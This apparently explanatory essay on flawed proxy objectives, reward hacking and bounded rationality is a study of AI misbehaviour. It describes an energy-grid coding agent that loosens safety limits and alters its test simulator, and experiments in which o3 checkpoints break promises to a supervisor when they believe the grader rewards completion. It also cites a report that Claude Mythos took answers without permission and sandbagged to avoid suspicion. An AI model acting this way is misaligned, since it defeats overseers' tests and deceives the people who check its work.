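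One example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer power outages and code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers can correct this flaw in the objective once they know about it, but they can't list every such flaw beforehand.

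Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. One acts without any information about its environment or what people want, so it probably falls over and does little good or harm. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want, so it might rearrange the whole world. A result is catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold T between the values these two robots achieve.

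Their main theorem gives the least information about the true objective that a proxy must contain to keep the agent at or above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(T‖v).

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. v is the average value achieved by maximizing an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The last term is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities T and v. If T is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. The proxy needs more bits as p shrinks because designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to be accurate for a great many of them.

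Four billion bits is only half a gigabyte, so how much the theorem matters depends on how small p and v are. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is prohibitive. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down. A safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of these outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than writing one down. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough. Their estimate therefore relies on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

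The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another would be. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this generalization helps little if similar outcomes are about equally hard to bring about.

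They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. An agent with limited optimization weighs λ times its expected proxy score against its KL divergence from a starting distribution, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A larger λ means harder optimization. The starting distribution is spread evenly over the best policies to choose without any information. As long as some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others, there is a proxy and a λ above zero that improve on these policies, however few bits the designers can supply.

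If the email assistant works this way, it multiplies each draft's probability by e^(λ × score), as the Boltzmann optimizer does. With the original proxy, the average true value rises from 0.49 at λ = 0 to 0.54 at λ = 1, then falls to 0.08 at λ = 3 and −3.8 at λ = 5. A little optimization favours the better ordinary drafts, but exploits also become more common, rising from 0.4% of drafts at λ = 1 to 43% at λ = 5. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall with real reward models. Goldilocks' Law establishes that a suitable λ exists for some proxy, but it doesn't cover every proxy or provide a way to find that λ.

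### Possible errors and likely ones

Several of these theorems prove that a harmful proxy could pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues admit that their thin spike is unnatural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. They consider assuming that training favours simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

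Skalse and colleagues likewise point out that a hackable proxy needn't lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and co-workers in which optimizing hand-built proxies caused reward hacking in five of nine settings. Hacking also needn't cause a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but that an argument that humanity will be permanently disempowered requires a much stronger kind of misalignment.

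The likelihood of a bad optimum also depends on the number of options. Suppose that each option has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being an exploit that outscores every ordinary option. The chance that an exploit scores highest is 0.1% in a search of a thousand options, 63% with a million and over 99.99% with ten million. A proxy that is very rarely wrong can therefore still be almost certain to rank a bad option highest. Real errors aren't independent, and many would promote a mediocre option instead of a terrible one, so a low error rate isn't enough to determine whether the optimum is bad. The calculation also assumes that the system looks for the highest-scoring option, which Turner doubts trained systems will do.

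### Uncertainty about the objective

An agent that treats its proxy as possibly mistaken may have reason not to maximize it. Suppose the email assistant assigns probability p to a confident safety message being worth −10, and probability 1 − p to it being worth 2, the value the proxy gives it. The message then has an expected value of 2 − 12p. This is less than 1, the value of the best ordinary draft, when p is more than 1/12, or about 8%. If p is 10%, the assistant sends the ordinary draft, but if p is 5%, it sends the safety message, with an expected value of 1.4.

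The assistant can do better if it can ask someone who knows whether the message is safe. With p at 5%, it expects to send the message 95% of the time and an ordinary draft otherwise, which is worth

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95.

It should therefore ask whenever asking costs less than 0.55.

Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the problem, however. An agent that averages over several possible objectives and never learns more about them is still maximizing a fixed proxy, the average. It needs further evidence and has to act on it. Marklund and colleagues limit their theorem to objectives that designers fix in advance, and suggest that agents could keep learning what people want by asking questions and receiving feedback.

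Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the proxy can work. In the recommender example, when an attribute is at s, raising it by one unit uses about 2s units of the limited resource, so people gain about 1/(2s) per unit of resource. At the start this gain is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so maximizing revenue helps at first. The advantage disappears when all the attributes reach 5. Suppose people keep replacing the proxy with one that covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest gains, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. Under the compactness condition and some assumptions about diminishing returns, the robot then converges on the best possible state.

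Neth objects that people who could measure every attribute and its current importance would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding plan is to monitor outcomes and switch the agent off when they get worse. But harm may take time to appear, and people may not be able to tell whether the agent caused it. The plan also requires an agent that lets people switch it off.

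## Do capable systems behave like ideal optimizers?

The theorems about flawed objectives mostly describe agents that find or approach the highest-scoring option. If nobody ever builds such an agent, a target defined at the optimum may not describe any real system. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that capable agents needn't work this way and that designers should stop using argmax as their model. His critics replied that his alternative has the same weakness, but in a form that is harder to see. Experiments on language models have since tested part of the dispute: what training leads a model to pursue, and how far the model can get in pursuing it.

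### An agent that aims for high grades

Turner considers designs in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them. Suppose the goal is to make diamonds, and the grader estimates how many each plan would produce. If training works perfectly, the actor aims only to find plans with high scores. A plan can score highly by producing many diamonds or by making the grader overestimate them, and the actor has no reason to prefer the real diamonds. The optimizer's curse affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate, but this actor makes it worse by deliberately searching for plans the grader overrates.

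In Turner's illustration, a mother wants her son to take school seriously. *Value-child* cares about working hard. *Evaluation-child* cares about choosing the plan his mother would rate as the most hard-working. The boys behave alike at first. As evaluation-child gets smarter, he notices that his model of his mother rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym teacher, whom she finds attractive, so he works a little less and spends more time in the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that scribbling certain marks on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for that plan, because it involves no hard work.

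The objection concerns what an agent is trying to do, not whether it compares options. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he isn't trying to get a high grade. He would be if his only goal were to carry out the plan he would rate as most fun out of all possible plans.

Turner doubts that easier goals or cleverer graders would help. He thinks a superintelligent actor would exploit a grader for petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe just as it would one for human values, so he attributes the problem to the design rather than the complexity of what people want. Even if a group of enhanced humans spent 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce, some long sequence of actions could impair them all and make them write down a huge number. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train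 a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence. His argument also applies to coherent extrapolated volition if the AI aims to propose plans that the extrapolated people would rate highly.

Unlimited search is risky because an agent that searches every possible sequence of actions must also score the plans that best exploit errors in its scoring. Considering one more everyday plan is harmless, since the agent can ignore it. Turner allows an exception for a designer who gives a score of 1 to chewing gum on a chair in one exact way and 0 to everything else. The argmax is then safe, but only because the designer has already chosen the plan. The email assistant's repaired proxy is safe for a similar reason, since the example contains only two kinds of draft and the repair covers both, whereas a real assistant can write any text.

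He dismisses two limited searches just as quickly. The first picks a random plan that clears a high diamond threshold, but that plan might still involve building a dangerous superintelligence. The second is a quantilizer, and he asks whether any top fraction of all plans, weighted equally, would consist mostly of plans that make real diamonds. A quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions would start from far safer options than one that weights all plans equally.

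### Can an agent avoid a bad search?

Turner prefers an agent that cares about diamonds directly, so that its values guide what it thinks about as well as what it chooses. In his story, value-child finds his friends at school discussing the video game Fortnite, predicts that the conversation will distract him during math, and makes an excuse to leave. An agent that can predict the effects of its own thinking could likewise decide not to imagine the most persuasive possible manipulator, because it would expect to be fooled and to make fewer diamonds. Exhaustive search is then a mistake by the agent's own standards, and a capable agent would avoid it.

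Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the agent and its designer may disagree about what counts as being fooled. If they have different ideas of a diamond, the designer can see a strange plan as an exploit while the agent sees it as a clever way to make diamonds. The agent will protect its own idea of a diamond, which doesn't help the designer if that idea is wrong. Byrnes also thought that Turner's argument applied mainly to simple graders that nobody updates. After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

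Another critic described an agent with fleets of diamond factories that finds a process that saves energy but adds impurities. At that scale even a 0.001% saving is large, so the agent has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. When it searches for processes that use less energy, it is therefore also searching for weak points in its concept of a diamond. A defender of Turner answered that the agent would be careful, perhaps by first finding a way to commit itself to a purity limit. That answer explains why the agent would guard its concept, but the agent must still have learned the right concept first.

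Limiting the search to save time doesn't selectively exclude bad plans either. Suppose the email assistant scores a random thousand drafts instead of a million. The expected number of exploits falls from a thousand to one, but the chance of at least one is still 63%, and an exploit outscores every ordinary draft. Turner's agent does better only if its values steer it away from exploits before it scores them.

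Competition might favour maximizers. If one company's agent accepts good plans while a rival's agent, with equal resources, looks for the best, the rival could win. Turner expects the reverse, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort defending its judgment against the worst of them. This is a good argument against exhaustive search, which no computer could carry out anyway, but a weaker one against a rival that considers ten times as many sensible plans. A company can gain from a stronger search without coming close to the argmax.

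Reflection could also make an agent more like a maximizer. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay for three swaps and end up with the original drink. An agent that noticed this cycle would have reason to remove it, and after removing enough of them, its choices would look like those of an agent with a single ranking of outcomes. But consistent preferences don't require a complete search, so an agent could rank ten plans perfectly without having thought of the best one.

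### What does training strengthen?

Engineers get the agent that training produces, which may not do what a capable agent ideally would. In reinforcement learning, reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. Turner argued in 2022 that reward therefore shapes a model without necessarily becoming what the model pursues. Betley repeats one of Turner's examples in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026): a learned rule that makes an AI grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. Reward can strengthen this rule even though the rule doesn't refer to reward.

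One of Turner's defenders imagined a scoring function that rates counterfeit money as highly as honest pay. A model that never counterfeits during training is never rewarded for it, so it doesn't learn to value counterfeiting. An opponent imagined a scoring function that overrates blue diamonds. Training would teach the model to favour blue, and if it later found a bucket of blue paint, it might paint its diamonds. The two examples are compatible, because a model can learn the scoring errors that training rewarded and remain unaffected by errors in situations it never reached.

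An agent can also use an exploit without having looked for one. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward-hacking*, in which a model gets high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, in which it reasons about what would get high reward and acts on the answer. A well-known game-playing program that sent its boat spinning in circles was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A coding model that refrains from cheating only because it expects a grader to catch it is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. Training found the boat program's exploit, so designers who avoid reward-seeking agents can still end up with exploits.

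Training can even spread traits that earn no reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with so few prompts and actions that its authors can calculate every average exactly. They use the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

Here s measures how strongly an action shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the action's probability. Suppose half of the email assistant's drafts flatter the customer, and these happen to be better written. If a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering draft by 1.2 and of every other draft by 0.8, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so the share of flattering drafts rises from 50% to 60%. In some of the simulations, reward follows the same course while the trait follows different ones. Engineers therefore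 can't tell what else the model has picked up just by seeing reward approach its maximum.

### Do models pursue their grader's approval?

Turner's claim fits an agent that has no concept of its own training. Some recent language models do reason about their graders, the automated processes that score their outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards.

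A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically when both parties want the same thing, so the researchers created a conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks and calculated

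grader gap = rate of comprehensions when graders prefer them − rate when users prefer them.

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. Without the conflict, a model that believed graders liked comprehensions might infer that users liked them too, and write them to please users. The researchers also did not state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test.

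To test the measure, they trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. They also examined a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The researchers then tested checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences among users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also gives figures for an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted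 tool that it needs to complete its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the invented documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It mostly kept its word when it believed that its grader rewards honesty, because of that belief. An engineer who saw only the kept promises might conclude that the model valued promises.

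The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents affected the results. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking can therefore grow during training, but two models are too few to show how often this happens.

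The variety of training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose reward-seeking starts out 100 times less common than a trick that works in only one kind of task, and each training step in which a strategy works raises its weight by 1%. If all 1,000 steps use that kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays 100 times more common. If the steps are divided equally among ten kinds of task, the trick grows in only 100 of them while reward-seeking grows in all 1,000, and reward-seeking ends up about 77 times more common. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking works equally well in every task, which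 may not be true of a real model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments against real training runs.

A reward-seeking model resembles evaluation-child in what it pursues, but it may search very little. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4, following that one visible cue without comparing many plans. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that Claude Mythos obtained a task's correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It therefore wasn't maximizing the visible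 score, though it might have been pursuing a high score that nobody would question.

### Does training go beyond repeated sampling?

A model may pursue high scores and still be unable to find the highest. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or mostly makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. They can use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to compare the trained model with many attempts by the original one. The email assistant's exploit appears in one draft in a thousand, so if producing it counts as success, pass@k is about 1% for ten drafts and 63% for a thousand.

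*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports the view that training mostly strengthens behaviour the model already produces. It analyses a method in which the model answers the same prompt several times, and training weights each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose the email assistant writes nine ordinary drafts that score 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and one exploit that scores 2. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.51. The exploit is then 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best ordinary draft only 0.5, so training reinforces the exploit more than five times as strongly. But at first, 99% of groups of ten contain no exploit, and training on them can't reinforce it.

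According to the report, the average reward R grows at the rate

dR/dt = κησ,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe and σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. If an answer simply passes or fails, σ is 0.5 when half the answers pass, about 0.1 when 1% pass, and 0 when none do. Training therefore slows down as the differences in reward disappear, and the report concludes that reward levels off at the "pass@k ceiling". Its authors also found that they could predict how common a behaviour would become more accurately by combining how common it was before reinforcement learning with how much more reward it earned than the alternatives.

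However, the ceiling can move during training because each new group of answers comes from the updated model. Suppose an exploit needs both an unusually confident tone and a false claim about safety, and each appears independently in one draft in a thousand. Both then appear in one draft in a million, or about once in 100,000 groups of ten. If the confident tone earns extra reward by itself, training can make it common, and then about one draft in a thousand contains the whole exploit. Training can therefore reach, in two stages, an exploit that the original model would almost never produce in a few thousand attempts.

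A language model typically gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost anything. Anyone who claims that training went beyond the original model therefore needs to state the number of attempts allowed. A designer who samples a model heavily before training may find the exploits that training will reinforce early, but could miss those that training reaches in stages. Training can make a very damaging exploit common even if it never produces the argmax of the proxy.

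## What does bounded rationality put in place of the optimum?

People and trained models rarely find the best of all possible options. Economists and computer scientists have therefore tried to define rational choice for someone with limited information and limited time to think, a subject they call *bounded rationality*. Most of their definitions still involve maximizing, but over something other than the choice itself, such as how long to think or which program to run.

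### What maximization demands of a chooser

Economists traditionally imagined a chooser who knows the options, has settled preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon spelled out what this calculation requires. The chooser has to describe every possible outcome exactly, which leaves no room for unforeseen consequences. Each outcome needs a value on a single scale, even if the choice is between two jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. The chooser also has to know what each option will lead to, or at least the probability of each outcome. Simon knew of no evidence that people do all this in any complicated decision.

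Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each side can go in about 10²⁴ legal ways. He tried a simpler method on two such positions. He looked for moves that led to clearly won positions and dropped any that an opponent's reply would spoil. He needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. This method finds a good move but not necessarily the best one. In 1956 he added that simple methods can serve an organism well because its surroundings have regularities that make choosing easier.

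Simon treated a limit on computation much like a limit on how fast an animal can run. Both are part of the description of the problem, even though they lie inside the chooser. In his later work on procedural rationality, he describes how he and his colleagues applied this idea to a factory. They had to set its production level period by period, and each decision affected the stock available for the next. A general method for finding the optimum would have needed far too much computation, so they assumed that costs followed a quadratic curve. This made the calculation quick and meant that they needed only average forecasts. They didn't believe that real costs were exactly quadratic, and asked only whether the factory would make better decisions with the calculation than without it.

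A lack of computing power doesn't explain every human mistake, though. Simon also reports experiments in which people had to guess the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% X's and 30% O's. Someone who always guesses X is right 70% of the time and needs no calculation at all. Most people looked for a pattern and guessed X about 70% of the time, so they were right in only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

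of cases. A theory on which people make the best use of limited brains has trouble with this result.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Suppose someone offers a small prize for naming a distant digit of π. The digit follows logically from what the contestant already knows, so a perfectly rational contestant would work it out, even if computing it cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this example to the statistician Leonard Savage, who wondered in 1967 whether the theory of rational choice could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that doing so would lead to a paradox but couldn't prove it.

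Another statistician, I. J. Good, did include the cost. He called ordinary maximizing *Type I rationality*. Under his *Type II rationality*, a person maximizes expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. For example, suppose that the email assistant has the repaired proxy and that each draft costs 0.01 to write and score. The best of n drafts is worth about n/(n + 1), so the assistant should maximize

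n/(n + 1) − 0.01n.

One draft gives 0.49, nine give 0.81, and a hundred give slightly less than nothing. Nine is the best number.

This was easy because the distribution of drafts was known. Good himself applied the idea to chess, where a player with a time limit has to decide which positions to examine. As Russell and Subramanian interpret him, a Type II player examines the set of positions that leads to the best move, out of all the sets that fit within the limit. But the player can't easily tell which set that is before examining the positions. Russell and Subramanian conclude that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. Good proposed a fairly simple rule for chess, but it was far from optimal.

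Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, describe something close to the paradox that Savage suspected. Suppose a program is looking for the best route, and each step it examines counts against the quality of its answer. The best possible result is then to examine only the steps on the best route. A program that also examines other routes, to make sure that none is better, falls short of that result because of the extra steps it examined.

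The winner in this comparison is a program that happens to go straight to the best route. On a different map it would probably do badly. The paradox depends on judging a program by a single problem, and it disappears if we judge programs by their average performance over many problems. Hansson and Mayer come close to this answer themselves. They imagine a general with two colonels, one who needs three days to prepare a brilliant battle plan and one who can produce a riskier plan in three hours. The general can't compare the plans because neither exists yet, so he has to choose between the colonels.

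### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian define rationality as a choice between programs. They call an agent *boundedly optimal* if its program has the highest value of all the programs its machine can run. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, a program's value is its average over the possible environments, weighted by how likely each one is. Thinking time needs no separate penalty if slowness already lowers a program's value in the environment, as it does in chess played with a clock.

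One of their agents has three rules for choosing an action. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and recommends an action worth 0.2 on average. The medium rule takes 5 seconds and averages 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and averages 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the next 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. The agent then acts on the best recommendation it has, and earns nothing if no rule has finished.

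If the agent runs all three rules in order, the quick rule finishes after 2 seconds and the medium rule after 7. The slow rule would finish after 14 seconds, which is always too late. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30% chance that it falls later, so the program is worth

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The same method gives the values of other programs, and shows what happens if the agent gets a machine that is twice as fast:

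| Program | Value on the original machine | Value on the faster machine |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium rule only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow rule only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

On the original machine, no program beats 0.25, and the rule that makes the best choices isn't the best one to run alone, though it is on the faster machine. Defining intended behaviour as the bounded optimum therefore means that the target changes when the company buys faster computers.

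Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Because the sequence started with a quick network, the sorter usually had some answer when the next letter arrived early.

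An exact bounded optimum is hard to find for anything much more complicated, so they also define a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there is some constant k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment,

worst-case value of the program on a machine k times faster ≥ worst-case value of any other program on the original machine.

The program needs only a faster machine to match its best competitor. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they call a sorting method efficient even if it could run twice as fast.

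This allowance lets one program handle many kinds of deadline. The program runs the best method for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and keeps its best answer so far. With the three rules above, it first does nothing, then runs the quick rule twice and the slow rule once, which takes 11 seconds in all. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as that of the best program on the original machine. But the definition allows k to be any constant, so it also admits programs that need a machine a billion times faster, which would be of little use.

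### Games with costly computation

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, imagine a game in which a player receives $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and receives $1 for declining to answer. Standard game theory ignores the effort of computing, so under it the best move is to work out the answer however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar if the number were long enough. Halpern and Pass therefore have each player choose a program instead of a move, and the payoff depends both on what the program does and on how much computing it uses.

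In one version, testing a number deducts 2 from the payoff, so a correct answer earns 2 − 2 = 0 and the best program always declines. But if the number is prime, a program that prints "prime" without testing earns 2. The best overall strategy is also the best in each case when computation doesn't reduce the payoff, but when it does, someone who already knows the answer to a case can often point to a program that would have done better in that case. A mistake in one case therefore doesn't show that an agent falls short of its bounded optimum.

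With two players, there may be no optimum to aim at. Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. Suppose a player loses 1 point for using a program that always plays the same move, and 2 points for using one that chooses at random. Against a random opponent, every move breaks even on average, so a player who switches from random play to "always rock" gains a point. Random play therefore can't be part of an equilibrium. But if neither player chooses at random, at least one of them could do better by changing moves, so the game has no equilibrium.

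The result holds even without a special penalty for randomness, for example when the first 10,000 steps carry no penalty and players can toss only fair coins. No fixed number of coin tosses gives a probability of exactly one third, so a perfect strategy has no fixed limit on its running time. But a player can get extremely close, and Halpern and Pass show that the game has an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. They also prove that exact equilibria exist under some natural conditions, such as when randomness carries no penalty.

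Penalties for computation can also lead to better results than unlimited reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if they cooperate and lose 3 if they both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator loses 5. If they play a known number of rounds, unlimited reasoners defect throughout, because both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Real people often cooperate, which Halpern and Pass explain by subtracting points for memory use. A player who begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move needs to remember very little, while one who plans to defect at the end has to keep count of the rounds. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, defecting in the last of 50 rounds gains only about 0.01, so it isn't worthwhile if the penalty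 for keeping count is larger than that.

These explanations depend heavily on the costs. Halpern and Pass point out that any strategy a computer can carry out becomes the best one if someone assigns high enough costs to every alternative. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know are imperfect because changing is a nuisance. That is a fair defence of a theory of human behaviour, but it helps a designer less. If an engineer can adjust the costs after seeing what a system does, almost any behaviour will count as bounded optimal. The definition rules out any behaviour only if the engineer measures the costs independently, for example in seconds on a given machine.

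### A price on departing from a default

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a version in 2013 that uses one general measure of cost, borrowed from physics and information theory. The chooser starts with a default distribution p₀ over the options x, which is what it would do without thinking, and can move to another distribution p at a price of β per nat of KL divergence. It then maximizes

F(p) = Σ p(x)U(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) ),

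where U(x) is the utility of an option. The solution is

p\*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) × exp(U(x)/β) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take logarithms of the solution and rearrange it to get U(x) = β log( p\*(x) / p₀(x) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into F makes the terms in p₀ cancel and leaves

F(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p‖p\*).

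The first term doesn't depend on p. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so F is highest when p equals p\*.

The price β determines how far the chooser moves from its default. If β is very large, U(x)/β is close to zero for every option, every exponential is close to 1, and p\* is almost the same as p₀. If β is close to zero, small differences in utility become decisive, because the odds between two options are

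p\*(x)/p\*(y) = p₀(x)/p₀(y) × exp( (U(x) − U(y))/β ).

In the limit, all the probability goes to the best option that the default could produce, or is shared among the best if there are several. Suppose the default picks option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, and B is worth 1 more than A:

| Price β | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

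The ideal optimum and the unthinking default are therefore two ends of one scale. Engineers use the same objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with reward as the utility and the starting model as the default.

KL divergence is a rough measure of effort in some cases. If the default picks an option once in a thousand times, always choosing that option gives a divergence of 6.9 nats, and someone drawing options at random from the default needs a thousand draws on average to find it. But the measure can be very wrong about computation, because it depends on how much a choice changes and not on how hard the choice was to work out. For a player who starts out undecided between "prime" and "not prime", becoming certain gives a divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, whether the number has three digits or three thousand.

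### Who finds the best program?

Simon's chess player and factory manager stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. Everyone else in this debate still maximizes, but over ways of choosing an action instead of over actions themselves. I. J. Good maximizes over ways of deliberating, Russell and Subramanian over programs, Halpern and Pass over each player's programs, and Ortega and Braun over probability distributions.

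The higher level can be much larger than the lower one. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. The memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Shannon's estimate of the number of chess games has only 121 digits. Most of these programs don't play chess, but somebody has to find the best of those that do. That search also takes effort, so a careful person would look for the best search method, and then for the best way to choose that method. The economists John Conlisk and Barton Lipman both studied this regress.

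Part of the difficulty goes away if we separate defining a target from finding it. Some program that fits in the memory must score highest, whether or not anyone identifies it, so the regress is no objection to bounded optimality as a definition. Lipman's work supports this by showing that, under certain assumptions, the endless series of problems has a well-defined limit. But a definition isn't enough for people who want to build or check a system, because perhaps nobody can find the program that meets it.

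Engineers can sometimes do the search once and then use the result many times. For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian prove that if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment over a long enough period, the work of finding the best sequence grows only with the square of the number of rules. With 40 rules, that work is trivial for a machine that will sort millions of letters. They also allow for errors in learning the rules. If each rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within δ of the truth, the finished program is within ε + 2δ of the bounded optimum. With ε at 0.02 and δ at 0.01, it falls short by at most 0.04. This works well for machines that do one simple job in stable conditions, but Russell and Subramanian admit that the strict optimum is probably out of reach for larger classes of programs.

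Halpern and Pass don't penalise players for the effort of finding the best program. They consider this reasonable if players have enough experience to know how every program behaves. Players may have that much experience with rock-paper-scissors, but an assistant that meets new kinds of email every week does not. They also suggest that the penalty for using a program could include the effort of looking for it. This explains why a player might stay with a strategy that someone else recommends, but not how to find a good recommendation.

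The exponential formula gives the answer directly, but it does not avoid the search, because calculating Z exactly requires the utility of every option the default could produce. For a language model, this means scoring every text it could write. Engineers approximate the solution by training, and then have to assess how good the approximation is.

Simon's reply is the only one that doesn't need a best procedure at any level. He accepts that one could factor in the effort of computation and calculate the ideal moment to stop. He illustrates the difficulty with a house seller who receives new offers each day. The best minimum price for today is the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting, but calculating it requires nearly complete information about all future offers. An ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches what comes in and adjusts. Nobody can prove that this is the best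 method, but a seller can compare it with one or two others and keep whichever works better. Comparing a few procedures takes far less work than finding the best of all procedures. The comparison still needs a standard, and Simon says people should state which level of rationality they are using when they compare procedures.

### Cheap computing and a wrong objective

All of these definitions take the objective as given. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, as the designer's statement of the problem. If that statement is wrong, the bounded optimum is the best way to use a particular machine to pursue the wrong objective.

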